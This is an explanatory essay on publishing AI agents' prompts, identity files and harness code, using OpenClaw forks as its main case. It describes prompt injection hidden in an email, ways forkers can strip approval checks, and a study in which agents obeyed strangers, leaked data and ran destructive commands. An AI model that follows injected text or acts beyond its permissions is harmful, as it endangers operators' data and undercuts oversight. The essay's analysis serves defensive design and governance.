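# Publishing AI agents' prompts, identity files and code, and governing the forks

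## What is released when an AI agent is published, and what is a fork?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. The software, called the harness, gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. It carries out the tool calls the model writes, feeds back the results, and repeats this until the model stops calling tools. The rest of the agent is plain text. Each time the harness calls the model, it puts instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's messages. Part of that prompt often comes from an identity file, which sets out the agent's character, values and limits.

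Some developers publish the harness and the text for anyone to copy. A copy that someone else changes and maintains separately is a fork, and the project it came from is its upstream. Programmers have forked each other's software for decades, but forking an agent is more complicated because the copied material contains only some of what keeps the agent from deleting the wrong files or writing to the wrong people. A forker can change that part but may have no way to change the rest.

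OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is a useful running example because its parts are easy to inspect and many people have copied it. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it on 24 November 2025 as Warelay. It had three more names (CLAWDIS, Clawdbot, Moltbot) before becoming OpenClaw on 30 January 2026, and version 2.0 came out on 30 August. Operators, the people or organisations who run a particular agent, install it on their own machines and give it orders through messaging apps such as Telegram. Cochran's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) called it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source code. By mid-November 2026, the tracking page Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) showed 394,500 stars (users' bookmarks), 87,800 forks and 2,390 contributors.

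The figure of 87,800 forks is a measure of interest in OpenClaw, but a poor estimate of how many altered versions are running. GitHub counts every copy made with its fork button, including copies that nobody changes and copies that exist only to send a correction back to the original project. It doesn't count copies that people download without forking.

The project's repository contains only part of an agent. It holds the harness, the code that builds the system prompt, and starter versions of the text files. The operator supplies the model, either by paying a provider such as Anthropic for access or by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Over the following weeks, the text files fill up with names, preferences and memories. *Agent workspace*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, advises operators to keep these files in a private repository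 and to store passwords and keys elsewhere. "Publishing the agent" can therefore mean releasing the general kit or the files of one particular agent that has been running for months.

### The workspace files and how they load

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so whatever makes today's agent the same as yesterday's has to be supplied again as text. OpenClaw keeps that text in files that a person can open and edit, in a folder called the workspace. The layout has changed over 2026, and the table lists the older files and what has happened to them.

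| File | What it holds | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name, "vibe" and emoji | Every session |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, priorities, how to use memory | Every session, including helper sessions |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session |
| TOOLS.md | Notes on local tools and conventions | Now a section of AGENTS.md |
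| HEARTBEAT.md | A checklist for periodic check-ins | Formerly every turn; heartbeat notes now go only into the scheduled check-in message |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term memory in summary form | Private main sessions |

The tool notes guide the agent but don't control which tools are available. If an operator writes "never use the browser" there, the agent can still use it. (The project's repair program moves an old TOOLS.md into AGENTS.md, according to OpenClaw's *What doctor checks*.) The heartbeat lets the agent act without a message from anyone. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-week live laboratory study in which twenty researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents. In that set-up, the harness prompted each agent every 30 minutes by default to work through HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needed attention, the agent returned a fixed acknowledgement, which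 the harness discarded. The scheduling was buggy, and the agents rarely used it to pursue anything on their own.

Suppose an operator sends a message asking the agent to clear old newsletters out of an inbox. The harness builds a new system prompt, as OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes, with sections on the available tools, skills and working folder. A skill is a reusable package of instructions for a task. The prompt includes only its name, description and location, and the model can open the full text if it needs it. The harness then adds the workspace files from disk, the conversation so far and the new message. The model might respond with a tool call to search the mailbox. The harness checks the tool call, runs it, appends the output and calls the model again, with the same files still at the top. A one-line edit to SOUL.md therefore changes the input to every model call in later sessions,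 without any programming or training.

By default, the harness cuts any single file at 20,000 characters, USER.md at 4,000, and all the files together at 60,000. When it cuts text, it adds a notice directing the model to the original file, but a rule in the missing part has no effect unless the model reads the original. If a required file is missing, the harness inserts a short marker and continues.

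The rule that the model receives these files every turn also has exceptions, which matter to anyone who relies on SOUL.md to set limits. An OpenClaw agent can start helper sessions, or sub-agents, for part of a task. These receive only AGENTS.md, so a boundary written only in SOUL.md never reaches them. When OpenClaw runs on top of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it avoids repeating the stable files with each message. In the standard set-up, it puts the persona in instructions for the parent agent alone, and new persona text does not automatically pass to Codex's own sub-agents. Extensions to the harness can also replace the files before they reach the model. The developers give the example of swapping SOUL.md for an alternate persona, so the file on disk does not prove what the model received.

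### The default SOUL.md

OpenClaw's starter file, the *SOUL.md template*, is about a page long and opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Most of the rest concerns manner. The agent should skip filler praise, hold opinions, and look things up before asking. A smaller part sets limits. The agent should treat its access to someone's messages, files and calendar as a guest would, keep private matters out of shared spaces, and speak as itself in group chats unless the user asks it to post on their behalf. Near the end, the agent is also told to inform the user of any change to the file. The last line is "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it."

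The invitation is a real one. In the set-up that Shapira and colleagues studied, the agent could modify all of its workspace files, including its own operating instructions. The request to tell the user, on the other hand, is just another sentence in the file that the agent is free to rewrite. OpenClaw does set up version tracking for new workspaces if the operator has the Git software installed, but a change enters that history only when someone, or the agent, commits it. An agent's identity text can thus drift away from upstream without any person deciding to fork it. (How much the text then matters to conduct is a separate question, on which the case of an agent called MJ Rathbun bears later.)

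The upstream project's maintainers also edit the text. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* followed the line on earning trust through competence with advice to be careful with external actions. Under the current wording, the agent should do what it is asked, fully, and check before public or outbound actions "nobody asked for". This caution appears narrower, since it no longer covers risky actions that the user requested. An operator who copied the file early still has the old sentence, so a copy can differ from the current template without anyone intending it.

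OpenClaw's developers intended SOUL.md to have a limited role. In their guide to the file, they recommend filling it with tone, opinions, humour and boundaries, and warn against turning it into "a security policy dump". Operating rules belong in AGENTS.md.

### Where a safeguard can sit

An agent's safeguards, meaning anything that limits harmful action, can be in four places. The first is the model's training. A developer trains a model to decline some requests and favour some kinds of conduct, and the result is spread across billions of numerical parameters, so a forker can't remove it by deleting a line. The second is the provider's service. A company that serves a model over the internet can screen requests and answers, cap usage and close accounts. Shapira and colleagues similarly separate what the provider sets (training and system-level constraints) from what the owner sets (instruction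 files, tool permissions and deployment settings).

The other two places are on the owner's side, and they differ greatly. The harness can contain coded checks, and OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes several. A tool policy sets which tools are available to the agent, and a "deny" entry always overrides an "allow". In a read-only session, the tools for editing and writing files are absent from OpenClaw's own list. When an operator approves a shell command, the harness ties that approval to the exact command, folder, environment and file contents, and refuses to run the command if any of these has changed since. If no person can be reached for approval, the harness refuses by default.

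The remaining place is a sentence in a text file. For example, OpenClaw's default rules for AGENTS.md sensibly include "Confirm destructive or irreversible actions the user didn't ask for."

The inbox example shows why that sentence in AGENTS.md is a soft limit. One of the newsletters could contain hidden text ordering the agent to forward the whole archive to a stranger and then wipe it. This is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in material that the agent handles. The rule and the order both reach the model as text in the same input. Because of its training, the model will usually give the rule more weight, but nothing guarantees this. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) classes the constraints in SOUL.md as soft because they work only through the model's interpretation, and a well-made injection can get past them.

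A coded check runs after the model has written its tool call. If the operator has denied the shell tool, the harness finds the name on the deny list and does not run the command. The limit is hard because it applies whether the call resulted from the email, a misunderstanding or an odd line in SOUL.md.

OpenClaw's developers also rely on code rather than the prompt to enforce safety, and their documentation now says so more bluntly. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *System prompt* called the prompt's safety text "advisory" and pointed operators to coded controls for enforcement. The current version reads "Risk is enforced at runtime, not in prompt prose." The prompt has changed to match. It used to include a Safety section, a short reminder not to seek power or bypass oversight. The current list of sections has no Safety heading. It includes a section called Care, which covers matters such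 as credentials and existing configuration files. Another section tells the model to treat a requested action as authorised if the tool for it is available, and to leave risk controls to the harness.

This design is defensible because it relies on the coded checks, which are more reliable than the prompt. It also makes it more important for copies to keep those checks. If someone forks OpenClaw and removes the approval checks but leaves the prompt alone, the agent is still told to get on with requested work because the checks will catch anything dangerous, even though they are gone.

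Hard limits also have gaps. OpenClaw's tool policy works by name, so if an operator denies the "write" tool but allows shell commands, the agent can still write files through the shell. The sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which the tools run, is meant to confine side effects. The workspace folder is only the agent's starting point, and without a sandbox the agent can reach the rest of the machine. Ge examined the source code from early March 2026 and found the sandbox off by default. Shapira and colleagues ran their agents inside isolated virtual machines, but gave them an unrestricted shell and no limits on tool use within those machines. The failures they list (obeying strangers, leaking private information, destructive commands) are best read as a record of what OpenClaw agents do with most restrictions off.

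Some checks fall between soft and hard. Ge proposes that a second language model compare each risky tool call with the original task and block it if the two don't fit. Code ensures that the comparison happens, but a model still makes the decision. On a benchmark of 1,081 tool calls, the five judge models tested blocked 93.0% to 98.5% of malicious calls caused by injected prompts or poisoned documents. Malicious skills were harder to catch, at 75% to 94% for the judges that struck a reasonable balance. The best judge that could run locally also blocked roughly 10% to 20% of legitimate calls. This kind of check is far more reliable than an instruction in the prompt, but less reliable than a deny list.

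A coded check is "hard" in the sense that the model can't easily get round it, but its code is in a public repository. An operator can switch it off in the settings, which the developers allow by design. A forker can delete it as easily as a line in SOUL.md, apart from the programming skill required. Only training and the provider's service restrain both the model and the forker, and neither restrains the forker if the weights are open.

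### The kinds of fork

Forks of an agent differ in which part the forker changes. In the simplest kind, the forker edits the text. Every operator who rewrites SOUL.md has made a small fork of this kind, usually in a private folder that public counts don't include.

Another kind edits the harness's tools, permission checks or prompt-building code. The result can be looser or stricter than upstream. NVIDIA's NemoClaw is a stricter derivative. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), NemoClaw applies a network and file access policy when it creates the agent's sandbox, and blocks any attempt to contact a host outside the approved list until the operator allows it.

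A fork can also keep the text and the harness but change the model. In OpenClaw, this requires changing settings but not editing code. Shapira and colleagues used the same harness to run two of their agents on Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6 and four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. A forker could go further and retrain an open-weight model before using it.

Last, someone can write a new harness from scratch. The best-known case is ZeroClaw, written in the programming language Rust, which had 33,400 stars on Trendshift's page in November. A rewrite copies no code, but it belongs here because the identity text carries over. According to ZeroClaw's *System Prompt Construction*, the program accepts identity files in OpenClaw's format. The same text can also move into harnesses that were never meant as versions of OpenClaw. Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, has its own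 SOUL.md, which is scanned for injected instructions and then placed first in the system prompt, according to Nous Research's *Personality & SOUL.md*. Its migration tool imports an OpenClaw user's SOUL.md, memories, skills and list of approved commands. It does not import the code that enforced those approvals, so they are enforced only if the new harness's developers write that code again.

The table shows which safeguards each kind of fork can remove. The middle column covers forks that use a provider-hosted model, and the right-hand column covers forks that run an open-weight model on the forker's own hardware.

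| Kind of fork | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text | Sentences in text files | Sentences in text files |
| Edited harness | Sentences and coded checks | Sentences and coded checks |
| Changed model | None outright: one provider's training and service replace another's | The model's training |
| Rewrite from scratch | Sentences and coded checks, if the author leaves them out | Sentences and coded checks, if the author leaves them out |

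The right-hand column omits the provider's service because a person running the weights at home has no provider to screen requests or close their account, whatever they change in the rest of the agent.

"Remove" is also a strict test, because new text in SOUL.md may weaken some effects of a model's training but cannot delete the training itself. A model may also refuse to follow a bad identity file. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which makes the table's distinctions less clear, though the fine-tuning runs on the provider's machines and under the provider's rules. A forker can also combine rows. Editing the harness, rewriting the text and retraining an open-weight model can remove every safeguard the original had, but a forker who makes the same edits and keeps a hosted model must still send each request to a company that can refuse it.

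## Why do developers publish prompts, identity files and code?

A forker can copy only what a developer releases, and until 2024 the companies behind the big chatbots released almost none of their instructions. Developers who do publish say the public should be able to read hidden instructions that shape the answers it gets, and users should be free to change a product or leave it. They also say publishing lets outsiders check the code for security faults, gives researchers real material to study, and lets other developers build shared standards on the published work. Four releases, two by Anthropic and two by xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok), show how far publishing achieves these aims.

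### Claude's system prompts

Anthropic announced on 26 August 2024 that it would publish the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps. In ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*, Shaked Reiner of the security company CyberArk said that publication mainly helps ordinary users, because attackers who want to study system prompts get hold of them anyway.

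Readers learned from the prompts. Claude 3.7's prompt had contained short instructions for trick questions that language models tend to get wrong. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, found that Anthropic had removed all these instructions from the Claude 4 prompt, yet the new model still handled a question about the number of Rs in "strawberry". This supported Breunig's guess that Anthropic uses such instructions as temporary fixes until it has a more durable one.

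The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The newer prompt has a long added section against reproducing lyrics. Anthropic added it within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. The new prompt also includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. When Willison sent Claude the same request, it declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl, as in the example, so at least this part of the published prompt was evidently in use.

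Anthropic has never published all of Claude's prompts, though. Willison's *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) relied on a leak for the prompts that describe Claude's tools. By November 2026 the company openly acknowledged that its release was partial. Its *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for each current model. Claude receives that version in some chats with web search turned off, while other chats use unpublished versions.

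These gaps can mislead a careful reader. The Fable 5 prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The 5.1 prompt has no such rule, which looks like a change of policy. But when Willison asked Claude about it, the model described detailed rules for ending conversations and attributed them to a separate block of text that the core prompt doesn't include. (A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but it fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.)

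Anthropic also leaves out the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork, the products in which Claude works as an agent. The public can therefore read much more about how Anthropic wants Claude to talk than about how it instructs Claude to act on someone's files.

### Claude's constitution

A system prompt adds instructions to a model whose behaviour has already been shaped by training. On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document it uses in training to set Claude's values. Claude uses the text during training to write practice conversations and rank possible answers.

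Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company published the constitution so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended, make informed choices, and send useful feedback. For instance, if Claude puts human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement, a reader can find out that Anthropic wanted this and why. Without the document, the reader might mistake this behaviour for a defect.

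A version of Claude's constitution was already public before Anthropic released it. Late in 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to output a long text about its values, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company used it in training. According to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the official version is over 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), more than ten times the length of the published Opus 4.5 system prompt. The release added an authoritative text and a licence.

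Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not match the document, and that the document doesn't cover some specialised models. Outsiders can use it as a standard for judging Claude's conduct, but they still have to measure that conduct themselves.

Anthropic also gave up its copyright in the constitution, so anyone may paste it into their own agent's SOUL.md, though they would not get the training that went with it.

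### The Grok prompts

xAI started publishing prompts after an embarrassment. In mid-May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Whoever made the edit had got round the company's code review. xAI promised to publish its Grok prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, to tighten its internal review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It didn't disclose what the edit had said.

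This was the second such episode. In February an employee had changed the prompt so that Grok suppressed answers about Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. (The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) dates this to 2024, but the news report it relies on is from February 2025.)

A public repository would probably not have prevented either edit, because an employee who avoids internal review can avoid the repository too. It might help people work out afterwards what went wrong. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, readers could find an instruction in the repository not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI then removed the instruction.

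*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) uses the repository to trace the next few days. The line disappeared on 9 July and returned, reworded, on 12 July. On 15 July xAI added an instruction that Grok's answers should come from its own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. This public record of changes was an improvement for xAI, which had disclosed nothing about its May edit.

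It didn't settle the cause. xAI blamed other sentences, which had never been in the repository. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, doubted that a prompt edit was enough to explain what happened. Bicking argued that other companies' models don't turn racist after a small change of wording, so xAI's approach to model safety must have been looser to begin with. If that is right, the most important fault lay in a part of the system that xAI hadn't published.

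The repository was never complete, and xAI later stopped maintaining it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited the company with regular releases and listed five sets of prompts, but none for Grok's personas, which include a romantic anime character and a conspiracy theorist. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had exposed those prompts by accident. In August 2026 xAI's GitHub page still showed 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update, and nobody outside the company could make it keep its May 2025 promise.

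### Which companies publish what

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts for their own chat services. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI released model weights, so anyone hosting those models could write their own prompt, but they said nothing about the prompts in their own services. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no prompts for their leading systems. By April 2026 Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes its chat prompts.

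With coding agents the pattern is close to the reverse.

| Company | System prompt of the chat product | Source code of the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly public since August 2024 | Closed (Claude Code) |
| OpenAI | Not published | Public (Codex) |
| Google | Not published | Public (Gemini CLI) |
| xAI | Partly public from May 2025, not updated between November 2025 and August 2026 | Public since July 2026 (Grok Build) |

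The French company Mistral released its coding agent, Vibe, in December 2025 with the prompts in separate, readable files. Kimi CLI and OpenHands are also open. Public prompts can be oddly specific. For example, Codex's instructions for GPT-5.5 forbid mentioning goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless clearly relevant.

Why would OpenAI publish Codex's instructions and keep ChatGPT's to itself, while Anthropic does the opposite? The companies haven't explained the split. One plausible reason for opening a coding agent is that it runs on the customer's machine, with access to the customer's files. Customers have more reason to want to inspect it, and secrecy is harder to keep. (Claude Code's source did leak, a case that belongs with the arguments for withholding.)

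### Do users want to read prompts?

Neumann and colleagues began by gathering 1,309 system prompts from nine sources and sorting their contents into seven topics, such as the AI's role, its communication style and its safety rules. Only 32 of the prompts came from official channels. Another 1,107 were instructions for custom chatbots, mostly short and written for a single purpose, and 170 came from public collections of leaked and open-source prompts. Researchers depend on what developers publish, and those who want to study the instructions in the biggest products still rely heavily on leaks.

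The second step was a survey of 109 English-speaking users. The researchers explained what system prompts are, showed real examples, and asked about benefits, risks, openness and control. The main results were these:

- 89% wanted some transparency. That combines 68% who definitely wanted it and 21% for whom it depended on the situation.
- 73% accepted that publishing prompts carries security risks, and 57% accepted that it could enable misuse.
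- The complete prompt was the most popular form of disclosure, at 27%, followed by a summary at 23%.
- 79% wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restriction.

The 89% deserves some caution because the sample is small and participants had already worked through several pages on the benefits and risks of system prompts before they were asked about transparency. It is also much easier to say you want a document than to read it. It may be more telling that most participants thought the security worry was legitimate and still wanted openness.

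Hardly anyone in the survey wanted a forker's freedom to modify an agent. Some participants said they wouldn't trust themselves to predict what their edits would do. If most users feel this way, they will benefit from that freedom mainly through forks that other people make, and they will have to judge whether those people knew what they were doing.

### Security review and Grok Build

In July 2026, users discovered that starting Grok Build, xAI's command-line coding agent, in a folder could send the whole folder to xAI's cloud storage. One user who ran it in a home directory reported seeing it upload SSH keys (which give access to other machines), a password database and private photos. Willison (2026) reports in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that xAI turned off default data retention on 12 July and promised to delete what it had collected. On 15 July it published the agent's code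 under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* described the release as an attempt to rebuild trust.

*xAI Open-Sources Grok Build Coding Agent* reports that xAI released the agent's code three days after a security researcher demonstrated a fault. People found this fault while the code was still closed, although the usual argument for publishing code is that outsiders will find faults if they can read it.

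Publication did help with checking the repair. Within hours, Willison had gone through the code with an AI agent's help and found that the old upload functions were still there, but one now returned only an error. He also found the system prompts, including an instruction that sub-agents should not reveal theirs.

Outsiders still had to trust xAI about much else. Source code for a program on a user's laptop can't prove that xAI deleted files from its own servers. xAI also says it had always respected users' choice to switch uploading off. The development history might have let outsiders test this, but xAI released the code as a single finished snapshot, so they can't see how earlier versions behaved.

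OpenClaw is a clearer example of source review working. Ge read the public code and found that the sandbox was off by default, without anyone having to lose files first. Still, a reviewer can only report a fault, and each operator then has to change the setting.

### Changing a product, or leaving it

xAI also promoted the release as a gain in independence, since users can now run Grok Build entirely on their own machines with a model of their choice. That is a real answer to the privacy problem, though the same change takes away the provider's screening of requests.

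However, xAI does not accept external contributions to Grok Build, so outsiders can't easily pass their improvements on to its other users. A programmer who writes a better permission check has to publish and maintain a fork, or hope that xAI copies the idea. OpenClaw, by contrast, has many contributors, and a good fix can go back upstream and reach everyone who updates. A developer that opens its code but refuses contributions removes one of the main reasons not to fork it.

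Users can switch agents more easily when products share formats. Grok Build supports AGENTS.md files and skills, according to Appwrite's *Grok Build open source*, so a user can bring instructions from another agent. xAI's programmers also adapted several tools from Codex and OpenCode, another open-source coding agent, and Willison judged that they had followed the original licences. They could not have adapted the Codex tools if OpenAI had kept Codex's code closed.

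Standards for disclosure are much further behind. In 2024 Reiner hoped that published prompts would contribute to common safety standards. Two years later, companies still decide for themselves what to release, how much of it, and when to stop. Neumann and colleagues propose treating prompts as versioned documents, with a log of what changed, when, why and on whose authority. A log written automatically by the serving system would have recorded the May 2025 edit, but one that employees filled in by hand might well have missed it. Neumann and colleagues also warn that models don't reliably follow their prompts, so even with a perfect log, behaviour would have to be tested separately.

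### Christiano's argument about risk

Another reason concerns AI safety rather than a product's users. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that sharing information about what language model agents can and can't do significantly reduces the risk of dangerous AI, even if it also attracts investment and speeds up progress.

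Christiano meant test tasks, results, descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, and any details of agent design that are hard to separate from these. That covers less than releasing a whole agent for anyone to copy.

One argument for publishing results about what models can do is that surprise is dangerous. Developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and governments tend to react to abilities they can see. Another is that people inside the field already have a good feel for what models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of publishing are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

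The second, more contentious argument is that better agents may not be bad for safety at all. An agent that works through steps in ordinary language is easier to supervise than a single, more powerful model whose reasoning nobody can read. Christiano also worried about an "overhang". In 2023 companies were spending billions on models and very little on the software around them. If that software mattered, someone could later make AI much more capable at little expense, and everyone else would have little time to react. Making the easy improvements early would leave fewer for later.

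Christiano's rough estimate was that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, might slow it by half a day later. A day of preparation later would be worth perhaps twice as much as a day now, because systems would be more powerful and the problems more concrete. The half day gained later would therefore roughly offset the day lost now. Christiano felt ambivalent about speeding up agents for this reason, and advised against doing it deliberately as a safety measure.

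The replies mainly disputed the second argument. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good on balance. But he expected companies to build agents instead by training models directly on long, complicated tasks, which would make the agents hard to audit. He also doubted that elaborate software around a model added much to careful prompting. Another commenter pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, whose developers had removed parts of the surrounding software one at a time and found that the parts mattered. Habryka accepted the example but not the larger point.

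The overhang argument has weakened more than the argument from surprise. By July 2026, Codex had 950,933 lines of code and Grok Build had 844,530, according to Willison's count. Size doesn't prove quality, but companies are clearly no longer neglecting the software around their models, so another public release reveals fewer easy gains than it would have in 2023. The case for sharing test results doesn't depend on any of this. Shapira and colleagues' two-week trial of OpenClaw agents is the kind of work Christiano had in mind, and the public harness made it easier.

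Another reply in the thread, about what people would have built anyway, is the most useful for judging a particular release. Testing a risky agent in a controlled setting is clearly worthwhile if someone is about to build the same thing regardless, but the case is much weaker if the testers are the first to make it work. Several capable coding agents were already public when Grok Build came out, and some of its tools were adapted from theirs, so its release probably gave a malicious forker little new. The first developer to publish a new kind of agent can't assume this about its own release.

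## Why do others withhold them, and does withholding work?

Attackers can read a published agent's files as easily as anyone else. They can learn from OpenClaw's public documentation that sub-agents never receive SOUL.md, and that an agent denied the "write" tool can still write files through the shell. Operators need this information, but it is just as useful to someone planning to hide an instruction in an email. That person can install OpenClaw, test many versions of the email on it, and send only the one that works. If the harness ran on a company's own servers, the attacker would have to test on the live service, where the company might notice and close the account.

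Publishing an agent's code also makes its limits easier to remove. In a closed program, a forker first has to find the approval check in code that people can barely read. With the source, they may only have to search for the check and delete a few lines, which a coding agent can do. Willison's search of the Grok Build code took hours with a coding agent's help, and finding the permission checks would probably take no longer.

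A release is also permanent, because the developer can't recall copies that others have made. A developer who withholds an agent can still publish it later. If a serious fault turns up after release, the developer can fix the original, but the forks won't change until their maintainers update them.

Another reason for withholding is the risk of impostors. Someone with the harness and the identity file can build an agent that looks and talks like a trusted one but sends the user's files elsewhere.

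Publishing also helps rivals. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that some of Claude Code's abilities come from its harness rather than from the model. A company has less reason to spend years on a harness if competitors can copy it the day it is published. OpenAI and Google publish theirs anyway, perhaps because they can earn money from the models behind them, but a start-up that sells only a harness has more to lose.

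### Would the least restricted forks win?

These objections all concern a single release, but another concerns what happens when thousands of variants compete. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection operates even outside biology wherever versions differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. He expected competition between companies and between armed forces to meet these conditions, and to favour AI systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power.

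Hendrycks was writing about AI development in general, but forks meet the same conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people run an agent and 100 of them use a fork without the approval checks. The fork is faster because it never stops to ask, so its users triple each season while users of the original double. After five seasons the fork has 24,300 users and the original has 28,800. One season later the fork is ahead, even though its users wanted only fewer interruptions, not a dangerous agent.

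Selection favours whichever forks people choose, and people sometimes choose safer ones. A business that has lost files to a careless agent may want a stricter version, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw is made for such customers. Maintainers can also copy the stricter version's permission checks into the original project. Outsiders can't build a stricter version of a closed product.

This reply works best when the operator bears the harm, because the operator then has a reason to pick the safer fork. It is much weaker for fraud, spam or harassment, where the operator may profit from the lack of limits while others bear the harm. For a very severe harm, the safety of the average fork hardly matters, since one bad fork could be enough to cause it.

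Withholding the code doesn't end the competition either. Closed products compete for users who dislike interruptions, and OpenClaw's own maintainers, not a forker, narrowed the caution about outbound actions in the default SOUL.md. Secrecy does reduce the number of variants and of people who can make them, but it leaves the decision about limits to a few companies under commercial pressure. Hendrycks proposed designing AI systems' motives carefully, constraining their actions, and building institutions that reward cooperation. Developers could apply the first two to open or closed agents, though a forker can undo much of that work on an open one.

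### What computer security learned about secrecy

Programmers and cryptographers argued about secrecy long before AI developers did. Armies once protected their messages largely by hiding how their systems worked, which is now called "security by obscurity". In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military system should not depend on secrecy, and that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain how this view became the consensus in computer security and ask how much of it applies to AI.

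Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can help. If a system already has the best available defences, an attacker who doesn't know the design has to spend time working it out. But they object to relying on secrecy as the main defence, because developers who do so feel safer than they are and lose reports from outsiders who would have found faults. They also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caution that openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix the faults they find.

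Modern cryptographers publish the method and keep only the key secret, since a stolen key is easy to replace. An agent's passwords and access tokens are like keys, while its harness is closer to the method. A deny list that blocks the shell tool works just as well against an attacker who has read it. An instruction in the system prompt works less well against an attacker who has read it, because they can write an injection to get around its wording. So a developer who is nervous about publishing a prompt may be relying on it for protection it can't give.

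Hall and colleagues think that three habits from computer security carry over to AI:

- **Stating what a system doesn't protect against.** Security engineers write a threat model, which lists the attacks a design should withstand and those it shouldn't be expected to. AI researchers have paid more attention to what their systems can guarantee than to what they can't.
- **Telling people about faults in stages.** The finder usually reports a fault privately, the developer gets time to repair it, and the details then become public. AI companies' terms of service often discourage this kind of research.
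- **Building public trust through experts.** Most people can't judge encryption, yet they benefit because specialists can examine it.

The comparison with security also fails in other ways. A conventional program is separate from the private data it handles, but a model's training data shapes what the model does, so a developer can't fully explain the model without raising questions about that data. It is also less clear whom to warn about a fault. If a model has memorised private records, the finder could tell the developer, the owner of the records or the people described in them, and their interests may conflict. Publishing the measure a developer uses to train or screen a model can also make that measure easier to game, a problem that Hall and colleagues say has no good parallel in security. An agent developer might therefore have a sound reason to publish the permission checks but withhold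 the exact instructions given to a second model that judges risky tool calls.

Another difference is how easily weaknesses can be fixed. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security because its weaknesses are harder to fix. For agents, this depends on which part has the weakness. A programmer can correct a faulty permission check in an afternoon, but a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions may last until the developer trains a new model.

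The case against obscurity applies less well to forks, mainly because the adversary is different. Kerckhoffs imagined an enemy who studies a system and then attacks someone else's copy of it, but a forker owns the copy and can delete the approval check. The case against obscurity is therefore a good answer to the worry that attackers will learn an agent's limits, but it barely addresses the worry that people will run the agent without them.

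On misuse, Hall and colleagues compare AI with encrypted messaging and Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing. Criminals use both, but security researchers have overwhelmingly supported them because the same functions protect journalists and dissidents. Hall and colleagues call the parallel limited, which seems right. It is hard to see how a missing approval check would protect a dissident, although a harness that runs without any company's permission might well do so.

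They answer the commercial objection by pointing out that technology companies long argued that openness about security would damage innovation, yet openness grew and doesn't appear to have crippled the industry. This is reassuring about the industry as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular company can survive giving away its main product.

### Secrets that the product carries with it

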